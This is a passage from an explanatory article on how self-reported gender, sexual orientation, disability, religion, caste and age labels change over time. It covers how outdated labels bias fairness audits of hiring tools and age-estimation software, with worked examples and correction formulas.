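|---|---|---|
| US adults, random sample (NORC) | Varied, 2014–2022 | 1.2% |
| US teenagers, random sample (NORC) | Varied, 2014–2022 | 9.6% |
| Students at 123 Canadian schools (Varatharajan and colleagues) | One year | 5.5% |
| Transgender children, siblings and a comparison group (deMayo and colleagues) | Six years on average | Under 20% |
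| LGBT youth from community groups (Real and colleagues) | Up to 27 months | 18.3% |
| Transgender and gender-diverse teenagers | 18 months | 28.9% |

Much of the difference comes from who is in each sample. In the Canadian schools, 96 percent of students who first answered "female" and 97 percent of those who answered "male" gave the matching answer a year later. Among the 198 who had described their gender differently, only 63 percent stayed outside "girl" and "boy", even counting a move to "nonbinary" as staying. A study that recruits mainly students who describe their gender in other ways will find a high overall rate of change, even if each group changes as often as it does in an ordinary school. An employer whose staff are mostly over 40 should expect a rate close to NORC's adult figure, and a social network used mostly by teenagers should expect a rate several times higher.

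Asking people about their gender more often also reveals more change. Of the 67 young people in Real and colleagues' study whose gender changed, 28 changed at least twice, often from cisgender to nonbinary and back. Comparing only the first and last answers would have missed many of these 28.

### Children whose dysphoria did not last

People who think that childhood gender identities are usually temporary often cite a group of older studies. From the late 1960s, clinics in North America and Western Europe followed children whose parents were worried that, for example, a son was too feminine or kept saying he wished he were a girl. According to deMayo and colleagues' summary of results from the two largest clinics, between 12 and 39 percent of the children researchers could trace still had gender dysphoria (distress at the mismatch between their sex and their gender identity) as adolescents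 or adults. Most of the others grew up cisgender, and many were gay or bisexual.

Critics argue that many of these children were never transgender. Real and colleagues point out that a substantial proportion did not meet the criteria for diagnosis, and that a child could meet the old criteria without identifying as another gender. Kristina Olson, who founded the Trans Youth Project, has argued that few insisted they *were* another gender. On that reading, a boy who liked dresses and grew up to be a gay man had not changed his gender identity. Several clinics also tried to make children more typical of their sex, so the results partly reflect pressure to conform.

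Kenneth Zucker, the psychologist who ran the Toronto clinic, replied in 2018 that most of the children who did meet the full criteria also stopped being dysphoric. He also suggested that letting young children live as another gender may make that identity more likely to last.

In an earlier report on the Trans Youth Project, 94 percent of the 317 transgender children were still living as transgender boys or girls about five years after their transition, 3.5 percent were nonbinary and 2.5 percent were cisgender. One explanation is that the children most likely to persist are also the most likely to transition. A study of gender-nonconforming children found that those who later transitioned had shown stronger cross-gender identities beforehand, and clinic studies found that the strongest cases were the most likely to persist. Zucker's explanation is that transition reinforces the identity.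 Both could be true, and separating them would require comparing similar children whose families made different choices about transition for reasons unrelated to the child.

The clinic studies matter less for someone with old gender labels than the debate about them suggests, because they tracked a diagnosis. A boy who attended one of these clinics and later lost the diagnosis was probably listed as "male" in his school's records the whole time.

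### New answer options and less safe climates

Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 employees have thought of themselves as nonbinary for years. The old personnel form offers only "male" and "female", so they each tick one. When a new form adds "nonbinary", all ten choose it, and the records show that 1 percent of staff changed gender when none did. This happens only once, because the ten will give the same answer the next time they fill in the form. If the company later removes the option, it will record ten more false changes.

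Some of the changes to "nonbinary" recorded in the Trans Youth Project may be late reports of an old identity, which would have raised its figures for gender change. Between 2013 and 2017, its researchers met few if any children who used "they" as their pronoun everywhere. The researchers accept that some children they enrolled as boys or girls might have called themselves nonbinary if the word had been familiar.

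The list of gender options can also shrink. In 2024, the US Census Bureau was testing the two-step questions for its largest yearly survey. In January 2025, executive orders restricted federal collection of data on transgender people, and Pao and colleagues wrote that they did not know when another large American sample would include such questions. People recorded as transgender in a 2022 federal survey may be unable to give that answer again.

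A hostile climate can also change people's answers, even when the form stays the same. NORC lists the perceived safety of reporting a minority identity among the reasons that answers change. After a new law or a new manager, someone who answered "nonbinary" one year may answer "female" or leave the question blank the next. People sometimes change how they live for the same reason, and Real and colleagues note that those who have gone back to living as their birth sex often cite outside causes such as social rejection. The labels alone can't distinguish an employee who is afraid to report their identity from one whose identity has changed. The people who hide their identity are also probably those who most expect discrimination, so new labels can be less accurate than old ones.

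Some of the recent growth in the share of people who identify as transgender may come from people disclosing an identity they already had. According to US government data that deMayo and colleagues cite, that share rose from 0.6 percent in 2014 to 2.8 percent in 2022 among Americans aged 18 to 24. Each year's figure comes from different people, so we can't tell from the rise how many individuals changed their answer, or how many felt the same way in 2014 but would not have said so in a survey.

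### Why 1 percent of adults is a large share of a small group

In the first year of the Canadian comparison, 198 students chose "I describe my gender differently". In the second, 205 students who had answered "female" or "male" switched to that answer or to "nonbinary". They were only 1.8 percent of all students, but they outnumbered the original 198. Of the 361 students who gave an answer other than "girl" or "boy" in the second year, 124, about a third, had also given an answer other than "female" or "male" in the first.

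The same arithmetic applies to adults. In a 2022 Census Bureau survey that Pao and colleagues analysed, 11,345 of 668,273 respondents, or 1.7 percent, were transgender, nonbinary or otherwise not cisgender. At that share, a dataset of 10,000 adults would include 170 people from this group. If 1.2 percent of the 10,000 changed their answer, as in NORC's panel, 120 people would change. Suppose that 60 of them left the small group and 60 joined it. The group would still have 170 members, but only 110, or 65 percent, of the original ones. The larger group would have lost 60 of its 9,830 members, or 0.6 percent.

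This is a rough illustration, because NORC's 1.2 percent also covers people who moved from one minority identity to another, such as from transgender woman to nonbinary, and people who ticked the wrong box. If a third of the 120 moved within the group, and half of the rest left and half joined, the retention rate would be 76 percent.

Mistakes by the majority add to the problem, as they do for small racial groups. The Government Statistical Service warns in *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026) that people with variations in sex characteristics are so few that those who tick the box by mistake could outnumber them. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, some respondents, notably those with weaker English, appear to have misunderstood the question asking whether their gender was the same as their sex registered at birth. The resulting figures lost their status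 as accredited official statistics in September 2024.

When someone's answers for sex at birth and current gender differed, the American survey asked them to confirm both, and anyone who reported a mistake could answer again. This catches many people whose answers differ only by mistake, but it misses a transgender respondent who mistakenly gives the same answer to both questions, because matching answers don't trigger the check.

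## How do sexual orientation, disability and religion compare?

Adults change the sexual orientation they report more often than their gender, and their answers about disability are even less consistent. About a third of people who report a disability in one survey report none a year later. Religion changes slowly, but about a third of Americans have left the religion they grew up in. Caste, which people inherit from their parents, hardly changes.

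### Sexual orientation

Surveys usually ask people to pick the word that describes their sexual orientation, such as straight, gay or lesbian, or bisexual. In the panel that NORC followed from 2014 to 2022, 3.7 percent of adults and 14.4 percent of teenagers changed their answer at some point. Both shares are higher than those for gender.

Mittleman (2023), in *Sexual Fluidity*, found more change in a US health study about tobacco use that asked the same people about their sexual orientation every year. About 1 in 11 adults changed their answer over five yearly surveys. The share was 6 percent among cisgender men, 11 percent among cisgender women and 35 percent among people in gender minorities. Some people in gender minorities may have changed their answer without any change in attraction, because "straight" and "gay" depend on a person's own gender. For example, someone who identified as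 a straight woman before transitioning may now call himself a gay man, although he is still attracted to men.

Mittleman also checked whether these changes affect conclusions about disadvantage. Sexual minorities were worse off on mental health, financial insecurity and substance use, and accounting for the changes made little difference to that pattern. This suggests that old labels can still give a usable estimate of the overall gap between straight people and everyone else. It is weaker support for using them to study one small group, because some groups change much faster than others.

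*Gender, Heteronormative Attitudes, and Sexual Identity Stability and Change* (Campbell and Silva, 2025) compared people's answers in an Australian panel in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Of 10,249 people, 3.2 percent changed their reported sexual identity between 2012 and 2016. Of 10,561 people, 4.1 percent changed it between 2016 and 2020.

| First answer | Same answer four years later (2012–16, 2016–20) | Changed to straight (2012–16, 2016–20) |
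|---|---|---|
| Straight | 98%, 98% | – |
| Gay or lesbian | 94%, 93% | 2%, 1% |
| Bisexual | 46%, 56% | 39%, 29% |
| Other | 25%, 31% | 67%, 46% |
| Unsure | 34%, 28% | 47%, 40% |

Only four gay or lesbian people changed to straight in either period, but the bisexual group was largely made up of new people each time. Of the 137 people who called themselves bisexual in 2016, 59 had also done so in 2012 and 67 had called themselves straight that year. Campbell and Silva think bisexual people may move to "straight" more easily because most of them feel some attraction to the other sex. They are less sure what "other" means, and some straight people may have ticked it because they didn't recognise the terms.

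Putting everyone who isn't straight into one group makes the label more stable. By Campbell and Silva's counts, 69 percent of the people in that group in 2012 were still in it in 2016. But with only the combined label, auditors can't tell whether a tool treats bisexual people worse than gay people.

The likelihood of changing also varies with people's social attitudes. Among women who weren't straight, the odds of later answering "straight" were 43 percent higher for each extra point on a seven-point scale of conventional views about marriage and family. Among men who weren't straight, the odds were 24 percent higher for each extra point of opposition to equal rights for homosexual couples. Some of these people may have changed how they see themselves, and others may have stopped reporting an identity they found hard to accept.

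An employer can't avoid asking people their sexual orientation again by tracking changes in their partners. All seven straight Australians who moved in with a same-sex partner between surveys changed their answer, but so did 393 who hadn't. Hu and Denier (2023), in *Sexual orientation identity mobility in the United Kingdom*, found that 6.6 percent of 22,673 people changed their answer between 2013 and 2019. These changes were closely linked to changes of partner, but guessing identity from a partner's sex substantially underestimated how often it changed.

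People also use different words for themselves on the same day. Holmes and Ghaziani (2025), in *Situational Fluidity and the Use of Identity Labels in Interactions*, interviewed 52 LGBTQ+ people and found that they used several terms and chose between them depending on who they were with. Some paired a newer word with a familiar one so that a conversation would go smoothly. Others used a safer word because they expected an argument about the one they preferred. Earlier research that Holmes and Ghaziani cite found that pansexual people, who can be attracted to someone of any gender, often say "queer" to avoid having to explain.

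Fifty-two interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest one reason two records can differ when nothing about the person has changed. A woman might call herself pansexual to friends, queer at a community centre and bisexual on her employer's form. Asking her again next year would not make the form more accurate. A short category list would hide most of these differences because it would put all three words in the same broad group.

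### Disability: the same total, different people

Many US government surveys identify disability with six yes-or-no questions about difficulty hearing, seeing, thinking, walking, washing or dressing, and doing errands alone. Brault's *Reliability and stability of the 6-question disability measure* compares the answers of 41,328 people interviewed in 2009, 2010 and 2011. The share reporting a disability was 15 percent every year. But of the 6,850 people who reported a disability in 2009, 2,321 (34 percent) reported none in 2010, while 2,538 people who had reported none in 2009 reported one in 2010.

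Recovery can't explain all of the change in reported disability. Most conditions that cause serious hearing loss get worse with time, yet more than half of the people who reported it in 2009 did not report it a year later. The same was true of serious difficulty seeing.

Brault used the third interview to separate inconsistent answers from lasting change. The method compares correlations, which run from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two answers the same person would give at the same time, and let *s* and *t* be how strongly true disability status in 2009 predicts 2010, and 2010 predicts 2011. If each year's true status depends only on the year before, then:

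- 2009 and 2010 answers: *ρ* × *s* = 0.578
- 2010 and 2011 answers: *ρ* × *t* = 0.607
- 2009 and 2011 answers: *ρ* × *s* × *t* = 0.555

Multiplying the two one-year correlations and dividing by the two-year one cancels *s* and *t* and leaves *ρ* = 0.63, so *s* is 0.91 and *t* is 0.96. True status was therefore quite stable from year to year, even though the answers were not.

If 15 percent of people report a disability and the correlation between repeated answers is 0.63, about 69 percent of those who report one (0.15 + 0.63 × 0.85) would report it again if asked straight away. The other 31 percent would report none. After a full year, 34 percent reported none, so most of the apparent recoveries were probably inconsistent answers.

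The survey answers were less consistent partly because the disability questions came near the end of a long interview and one family member could answer for another. The model is also simplified, and Brault doubts that its main assumption holds.

Ward, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Disability items from the current population survey (2008-2015)*, put more weight on real change. They linked the answers of 721,178 Americans and found that 17 percent reported a disability at some point, but only 3 percent consistently reported the same set of disabilities. People with consistent answers differed demographically from people whose answers varied. Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions identify two groups, one with permanent and one with temporary disabilities. The evidence is suggestive, but error could produce the same pattern, because people with mild difficulties are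 more likely to switch between yes and no and may well be younger than people with severe ones.

### Recovery, bad days and new questions

British data show a similar pattern to Brault's. The Life Opportunities Survey counted people as having an impairment if they had at least moderate difficulty with something and it limited what they could do. After one year, 34 percent of those with an impairment no longer reported one, according to Wired-Gov's *Study shows the changing nature of disability and people's life opportunities* (2012). The Office for National Statistics (2015) found that the figure was 35 percent after about three and a half years. If most of these people had recovered, the share should have kept growing. By contrast, the share of previously unimpaired people who reported an impairment rose from 8 percent after one year to 18 percent after about three and a half. The comparison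 is rough because statisticians later changed the weighting and revised the one-year estimates, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Life Opportunities Survey*.

Younger people are much more likely than older people to recover from an impairment. Half of those aged 16 to 24 with an impairment no longer reported any after three and a half years, compared with 18 percent of those aged 75 and over. In the older group, 41 percent of those who started without an impairment had acquired one by then. In an American study that followed people from their early fifties, 37 percent of those who developed difficulty with everyday tasks such as bathing or shopping had recovered within two years, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *cohort study suggests that functional impairment and decline are common*.

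Other conditions come and go. Long-term pain was the impairment that people in the British survey most often started reporting and most often stopped reporting. *Revisiting unstable disability and the fluctuations of frailty*, a study of older adults who were questioned repeatedly, found that frail people's reported difficulties could rise and fall sharply within a few weeks. One answer from these people records only how they were doing that week, so it would be better to ask how often the difficulty occurs.

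The wording of a question can affect measured disability more than recovery or bad days do. In a 2022 trial, the US Census Bureau gave some households its usual yes-or-no questions and others a version with four answers, from "no difficulty" to "cannot do at all". Young (2023), in *Census Bureau Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACS Disability Questions*, reports that 13.9 percent had a disability by the usual questions. With the four-answer version, the figure was 8.1 percent counting only the two most severe answers and 31.7 percent counting "some difficulty" as well. One person who chose "some difficulty" was recovering from foot surgery, and another had a pinched nerve that troubled him more on some days than others.

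The bureau proposed to adopt the new questions with the stricter cut-off. Most of the more than 12,000 comments on its proposed survey changes raised concerns about the disability questions, including that the number of disabled people would appear to fall and that the new figures wouldn't be comparable with the old. In February 2024 the bureau kept the old questions, according to its *Next Steps on the American Community Survey Disability Questions* (2024). Its director later promised no change in 2025 or 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions*. Disability figures are also hard to compare in the UK, where *Understanding disability from a secondary data lens perspective* counted 137 disability-related questions in 32 surveys.

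The share of people who are disabled can also change, though it stayed flat in Brault's data. In the UK, 24.8 percent of working-age people were disabled in spring 2024, about 50 percent above the 2013 rate, according to the Economics Observatory. A British employer still using disability labels from 2013 would probably miss many of its disabled staff.

Recovery doesn't always make an old label wrong. British and American discrimination law also protects people who had a disability in the past, so an employee who recovered from cancer can still belong to the protected group. The employer should keep her label but stop using it to decide what equipment she needs now.

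### Religion

Religious labels mostly change because people leave the religion of their childhood. In the Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24, 35 percent of American adults had left the religion they grew up in for another or for none. About six people had left Christianity for every one who had joined.

That figure covers each person's whole life up to the interview, so it isn't comparable to a four-year rate. Spread evenly over 30 years of adulthood, it would come to a little over 1 percent of people a year. The figure also misses anyone who left a religion and returned to it.

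The rate at which people leave their childhood religion varies widely by country. In a Pew survey of 36 countries, half of South Korean adults no longer belonged to their childhood religion, but in India, Nigeria, Israel and Thailand at least 95 percent still did. The rate also depends on the categories used. The share of American adults who had left was 28 percent in this survey, probably lower because it treated all Christians as one group and so didn't count moves between Protestant and Catholic churches.

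The religion a person reports may still be the wrong label for a test for hiring discrimination. Suppose a man named Mohammed stopped being a Muslim at 20. A recruiter who turns down Muslim applicants and sees only his name would take him for a Muslim, so the label that explains the rejection is the religion he left.

### Caste

Caste is a useful contrast because the rule that assigns it gives people almost no way to change it. In India a child normally takes the parents' caste, usually the father's if they differ, and a change in feelings, health or address does not alter it. People can hide their caste from strangers, for instance by dropping a surname that reveals it, but their family's neighbours will still know it.

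The legal category is less fixed. India reserves university places and government jobs for the Scheduled Castes, groups once treated as "untouchable". The official list differs between states, so a caste may be listed in one state but not in another. Indian law also limits the status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. A Dalit (a member of one of these castes) who converts to Christianity therefore loses the legal label, although upper-caste neighbours may treat the convert as before. An employer that recorded only "Scheduled Caste: yes" would have to ask again after a conversion or a change in the list, while one that recorded the caste itself could update the category without asking about caste again.

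### The axes side by side

The figures below cover different periods and populations, so only the large differences between rows mean much. They also include every changed answer, even when the person's sexual orientation, disability or religion stayed the same.

| Axis | What moves | How fast | Can the direction be foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The answer, the category list, the country's rules | 6–7% of US adults within about ten years, and nearly as many within months | Partly: multiracial people often switch to a single race |
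| Gender | Identity, willingness to report it, the options offered | 1% of US adults and 10% of teenagers over up to eight years | Rarely for one person; among the young, more often towards nonbinary |
| Age | Time since birth | One year every year | Yes, exactly |
| Sexual orientation | Identity, and the word chosen for it | 3–4% of Australian adults in four years; about half of bisexual people | Partly: bisexual people often move to "straight", gay people rarely do |
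| Disability | Health, good and bad days, the wording of the question | About a third of those reporting one report none a year later | Partly: older people gain impairments more often and lose them less often |
| Religion | Belief and membership | 35% of US adults since childhood; under 5% in India | Often, in the US: away from Christianity |
| Caste | Almost nothing, except the legal category | Close to zero for the caste itself | Yes: an official list changes, or the person converts or moves to another state |

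## Does age ever need to be asked again?

An employer that stores its applicants' birth dates never has to ask their age again, because it can calculate how old each person was on any day. Many fairness researchers instead use age brackets such as "30 to 39", which go out of date at a predictable rate. Calculating a person's age can't update old photographs or recordings, and it doesn't give the age they appear to be.

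### Calculating age

A person's age on a given day is that day's year minus their birth year, minus one more if their birthday hasn't come yet that year. For example, an applicant born on 12 May 1985 applies for a job on 3 March 2025 and again on 20 June 2025. He is 39 in March, before his birthday, and 40 in June.

The calculation should use the date of the hiring decision, not the date of the audit. In the United States, the *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967* (EEOC, 1967) protects people aged 40 and over, so Ben was outside the protected group for his first application and inside it for his second. An auditor who used the audit date would put both applications in the protected group.

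Such a calculation may have to cover several years, as a current lawsuit shows. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WFTV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide groups of people who applied over six years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse this and to break up the existing age group, arguing that it made none of the hiring decisions. Many people who applied repeatedly over six years will have turned 40 during that time, so anyone analysing the data needs the date of each application as well as each applicant's birth date.

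### How fast a bracket goes out of date

Suppose 1,000 people with ages spread evenly from 30 to 39 fill in a form, and the file records only that age bracket. Three years later, the 300 people who were 37, 38 or 39 have left the bracket. If a bracket covers *w* years and ages are evenly spread, the share of people who have left it after *t* years is *t*/*w*, until everyone has left. A bracket of 20 to 39 loses only 15 percent in three years.

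Ages are rarely spread so evenly. If 500 of the 1,000 people were aged 30 to 32 and the other 500 were spread evenly over ages 33 to 39, three-sevenths of the older group would turn 40 within three years. That is 214 people, or 21 percent of the 1,000.

A label of "40 or over" stays correct for the rest of a person's life, but "under 40" becomes wrong when the person turns 40. Outdated age labels therefore undercount the older group. Outdated race and gender labels often still give about the right size for each group, because people move in both directions.

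An employer that also recorded the date of the form can recover some of the lost information. Everyone who was 30 to 39 in 2016 is 40 to 49 in 2026, so the employer again knows which side of 40 they are on. In the years between, it has to guess. After three years, "under 40" is still the better guess but is wrong for 30 percent of them. After five years, either guess is wrong for half.

Age brackets can also divide people at the wrong age. Wang observes that fairness researchers often use arbitrary brackets, and she criticises a popular test of language models that compares people over 60 with people under 60. She suggests using the legal line at 40 to choose better groups. An employer that recorded only a bracket of 35 to 44 can't split it at 40, even on the day it collects the data. Wang also mentions an American law of 1975 on programmes with federal funding, which covers other age groups,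 and notes that India has no specific protection for age. An employer with birth dates can calculate whichever groups it needs.

### Birth date, birth year or bracket

The drawback of a birth date is that it helps to identify people. In a town of 20,000 residents whose ages are evenly spread from 0 to 79, there are about 29,200 possible birth dates and 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. If the residents are spread randomly across these combinations, about 71 percent of them have one that nobody else shares. Someone with a list of the residents' names, sexes and birth dates could therefore identify the people in most rows of a dataset that records birth date and sex, even if its owner had deleted the names.

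Recording age less precisely protects people better but causes more mistakes. The last column of this table counts the people the employer would put on the wrong side of the age-40 cutoff three years after collecting the data, assuming a workforce spread evenly from 20 to 64.

| What the employer stores | Residents with the same entry and sex | Workers on the wrong side of 40 after three years |
|---|---|---|
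| Birth date | Usually one | None |
| Birth year | 125 | At most about 1% |
| Ten-year bracket (30 to 39) | 1,250 | 7% |
| "Under 40" or "40 or over" | 5,000 | 7% |

Birth year is probably the best compromise for most employers. In 2026, it leaves doubt only about whether people born in 1986 have turned 40. The error stays this small however old the data is, because only one birth year is ever in doubt.

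The last two rows have the same error, but an employer that stored brackets can fix it by asking fewer people. It has to ask only those recorded as 30 to 39, about 22 percent of the workforce, rather than the 44 percent recorded as "under 40."

An employer may not need to keep birth information to audit past decisions. It can work out whether each applicant is 40 or over on the day of the application, store that answer with the application and delete the birth date. The label stays correct because nobody's age on a past day can change. The employer can reuse it for the person's next application only if the answer was "40 or over".

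### The same age in a different generation

Updating an age label is sometimes a mistake. A woman who was 25 in a photograph from 2016 is now 35, but the face in the picture is still a 25-year-old's, so 25 remains the right label for testing how well software handles young faces. Ages can also be used to date a photograph if the people's birth dates are known. *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025) estimates the year of a photograph from the ages of the faces in it, and tests this on a collection of 1.6 million images connected with films.

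Data can become outdated even when its age labels are correct. People who were 25 in 2016 were born around 1991, and people who are 25 in 2026 were born around 2001. These two birth cohorts may differ in their slang, hairstyles and use of phones. Recordings of 25-year-olds speaking in 2016 are still labelled correctly, but they may be a poor guide to how 25-year-olds talk now. Relabelling them wouldn't help, so a company would need new recordings.

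Cohorts also make it harder to explain a gap between age groups. *Faces or Models?* (2026) tested five programs that recognise facial expressions on three age groups. All five lost accuracy steadily with age, by 12 to 15 percentage points from the youngest group to the oldest, except on happy faces, which they recognised almost perfectly at every age. If all the photographs in such a test date from the same few years, the older people were also born earlier. The gap could then come from wrinkles, which the next generation will also have, or from habits of posing, which it may not share.

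Data from a second date can help. Suppose a company's speech program gets 10 percent of words wrong for 50-year-olds in 2016 and 15 percent for 60-year-olds. The company tests the same program on new recordings in 2026, when the 50-year-olds have turned 60.

| Why the program did worse with 60-year-olds in 2016 | Expected error for 60-year-olds in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ageing changes the voice | 15% |
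| People born around 1956 speak differently | 10% |

The company can keep using its old estimate of the gap only in the first case. Real results would be harder to interpret, because microphones may have improved between the two tests. No statistical method can fully separate the effects of age, cohort and date without further assumptions, because any two of them determine the third.

### How old a person looks

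Recruiters often don't know an applicant's birth date and react to how old the person seems. A test for that kind of bias needs perceived age, even though the law uses actual age. Researchers often use software to estimate perceived age from photographs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public test of software that estimates age from photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. It uses the mean absolute error, which is the average number of years by which a program's estimates are too high or too low. In the August 2025 update, the lowest error for people aged 18 to 24 was 1.9 years on arrest photographs and 2.6 on visa photographs. The worst program's error on the visa photographs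 was 10.5 years. Errors were generally larger for women, and they also varied with region of birth and picture quality.

Software that estimates age from faces is improving. In 2014, NIST found that the best program came within five years of the true age for 67 percent of faces in visa photographs, with an average error of 4.3 years. By 2024, NIST reported, the lowest error on the same kind of photographs was 3.1 years. In May 2026, errors and differences between demographic groups were still shrinking among the newest programs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

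Age is harder to estimate from photographs of older people. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) trained a program on photographs from Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and tested it on 283,515 others. The average error was 2.94 years overall, 0.75 years for children up to 5, and between about 3.8 and 4.4 years for people over 45. The program tended to guess too high for young people and too low for old ones, switching somewhere between 30 and 40. When it had to decide whether people were at least 60, it classified 21 percent of those aged 60 or over as younger.

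A program that estimates age with an average error of three years will put some people on the wrong side of the legal line at 40. A 41-year-old is misclassified if the estimate is more than one year too low, a 42-year-old if it is more than two years too low, and so on. If ages are evenly spread, the expected number of people misclassified on both sides of the line equals the number in three one-year age groups. In a workforce aged 20 to 64, that is 7 percent, and an "under 40" label that is three years old is wrong for the same share. The old label's mistakes all go one way, since it still counts people as under 40 after they turn 40, while the program's mistakes go both ways and partly cancel in the totals.

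Programs that estimate age brackets have the same weakness. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested the widely used FairFace on photographs of people whose ages were known. FairFace assigned the right bracket to about 86 percent of them, and most mistakes were between adjacent brackets, such as 20 to 39 and 40 to 59. Confusing those two puts a person on the wrong side of the legal line at 40.

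Athar and colleagues also found that their program's estimates are closer to how old people look than to how old they are. On a public dataset with people's real ages and observers' guesses of how old they looked, the program's average error was 4.75 years against the real ages and 4.22 against the guesses. This is an advantage when testing what recruiters see, but a flaw in a legal test of age discrimination.

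Perceived age has to be collected again because it can't be calculated from an old label. Genes, habits and sun exposure make people age at different speeds, so someone who looked 35 five years ago may look 37 or 45 now. A new label needs a recent photograph or a new observer.

### Where the birth date itself is doubtful

All of this assumes the recorded birth date is right. In Aadhaar, it is whatever date the person declared. Athar and colleagues list approximate birth dates, misread handwriting and swapped digits among the sources of error, and some people lie because age decides who gets benefits. Indian government auditors found 57,394 people under 60 drawing old-age pensions.

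A photograph can help find the largest errors. The program's estimate differed from the declared age by ten years or more in 1.5 percent of the test records, which officials could check by hand. It differed by five years or more in 19.5 percent, but many of those cases are probably the program's own mistakes. A more basic problem is that the program was trained on declared dates, so if officials in one district habitually recorded people as older than they were, it could learn to make the same error. Athar and colleagues recommend comparing a person's own records from different years, which can reveal contradictions without asking anyone again.

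Asking for someone's age again helps if they made a mistake the first time or have since obtained a document showing their birth date, but someone who has never known their birth date can only guess again.

Countries have also counted age differently. In some cultures a baby is one year old at birth. *Age (social construct)* cites a newspaper report from June 2023 that South Koreans had become "a year or two younger" when the country changed its system. A Korean who wrote "40" on a form in 2022 could have been 38 or 39 under the international system, below the American cutoff of 40. A birth date avoids this ambiguity because it is the same under both systems.

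### Age as a social construction

In their 2023 review *The Social Construction of Age*, the sociologists Sasha Johfre and Aliya Saperstein argue that researchers pay too little attention to what age is. Johfre and Saperstein treat age as a system of inequality and recommend measuring several dimensions of it, including years since birth, birth cohort and physical appearance (CSDE, *New Research Co-authored by Johfre Examines the Social Construction of Age*, 2024). In later work on healthcare, Johfre and a co-author examined how people come to see the line between child and adult as natural (CSDE, *Johfre and Colleagues Study the Social Construction of Age*, 2024).

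They accept the arithmetic but argue that a person's age in years can be a poor stand-in for whatever other people are reacting to. In an essay on workplaces, Johfre writes that a team with a good mix of ages should include grandparents and childless people, not only people in their 20s and their 60s. Two applicants aged 45 might be a new mother and a grandmother. An employer might unfairly reject the first because she has a baby and the second because she seems close to retirement. An auditor who has only their birth dates would put both in the same group and miss the difference.

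This is a good reason to collect more than birth dates in a study of how age discrimination works, but a weaker one in an employer's routine audit. The law is based on age in years, and questions about children and retirement plans are intrusive and could themselves invite discrimination. A less intrusive option is to ask people how old others usually think they are, much as some German surveys ask people whether others take them for foreigners. Unlike a birth date, the answer would need to be collected again every few years.

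## How far does an out-of-date label distort a fairness measurement?

Out-of-date labels usually make the gap between two groups look smaller than it is. If the people who changed group now have the same outcomes as everyone else in their new group, the measured gap shrinks by a known proportion, so a tester can correct it. But people who change group often have different outcomes from the rest of their new group, and old labels can then make the gap look too small or too large. Correcting that error takes information about the people who changed.

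### If outcomes depend only on the current group

Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 percent of the applicants who belong to group A today and 40 percent of those who belong to group B, a gap of 10 points. The tester's labels are several years old, and 2 percent of the people labeled A now belong to B, while 10 percent of the people labeled B now belong to A. Suppose also that a person's chance of selection depends only on their current group.

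Each recorded group is then a mixture:

- Recorded in A: 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 40 = 49.8 percent selected
- Recorded in B: 0.90 × 40 + 0.10 × 50 = 41.0 percent selected

The measured gap is 8.8 points. To get the general rule, let *p* and *q* be the true selection rates of A and B, *a* the share of people recorded in A who now belong to B, and *b* the share recorded in B who now belong to A. The rate for recorded A is *p* − *a*(*p* − *q*), and the rate for recorded B is *q* + *b*(*p* − *q*). Subtracting one from the other gives:

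measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this rule for training fair models. The rule also holds for the share of qualified people a tool selects, if the tester counts *a* and *b* among qualified people only.

Under this rule, old labels can't create a gap where none exists, and they can't reverse one unless *a* and *b* add up to more than 1. But they can hide most of a gap. Only about a third of the Americans recorded with two or more races in 2010 were recorded that way again later in the decade. If a third of the people recorded in group B still belong to it, the rest now belong to A and *a* is still 2 percent, then the selection rate for recorded B is 46.7 percent. The measured gap is 3.1 points, which a tester might well attribute to chance.

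Even a slightly smaller measured gap can change whether a tool appears to meet a legal rule of thumb. A tool that selects 50 percent of A and 39 percent of B has a ratio of 0.78, below the American warning line of 0.8. With the first set of error rates, the old labels give 49.8 and 40.1 percent, a ratio of 0.81. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) warns that small shifts in a group's rate can change the ratio greatly. If a tool selects 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, overstating the second rate by half a point raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75.

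The tester can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by (1 − *a* − *b*). In the first example, 8.8 ÷ 0.88 recovers the 10-point gap. She can estimate *a* and *b* by collecting labels again from a random sample of each recorded group. But the division also magnifies chance errors. For the group that kept a third of its members, a measured gap of 3.1 points with a margin of error of 2 becomes 10 points with a margin of more than 6.

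Collecting every label again helps only if the new labels are more accurate. In the invented town where each survey mislabelled 1 percent of people, half of those recorded in the small group didn't belong to it. The measured gap would be about half the true one in both surveys. Combining the two surveys would work better, because 98 of the 99 people recorded in the small group both times really belong to it.

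### If the people who changed are unusual

Now suppose the tool has selected 45,000 of the 90,000 people recorded in A and 4,000 of the 10,000 recorded in B, a gap of 10 points. The employer then asks everyone for their group again. Everyone in A gives the same answer, but 1,000 people from B, all of whom the tool had selected, now report A. The selection rate is now 46,000 out of 91,000 in A, or 50.5 percent, and 3,000 out of 9,000 in B, or 33.3 percent. The gap has risen to 17.2 points, although the tool's decisions have not changed.

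The result depends on how many of the 1,000 the tool had selected:

| Selected among the 1,000 who moved | Rate in B | Rate in A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 49.5% | 5.0 points |
| 400, like the rest of B | 40.0% | 49.9% | 9.9 points |
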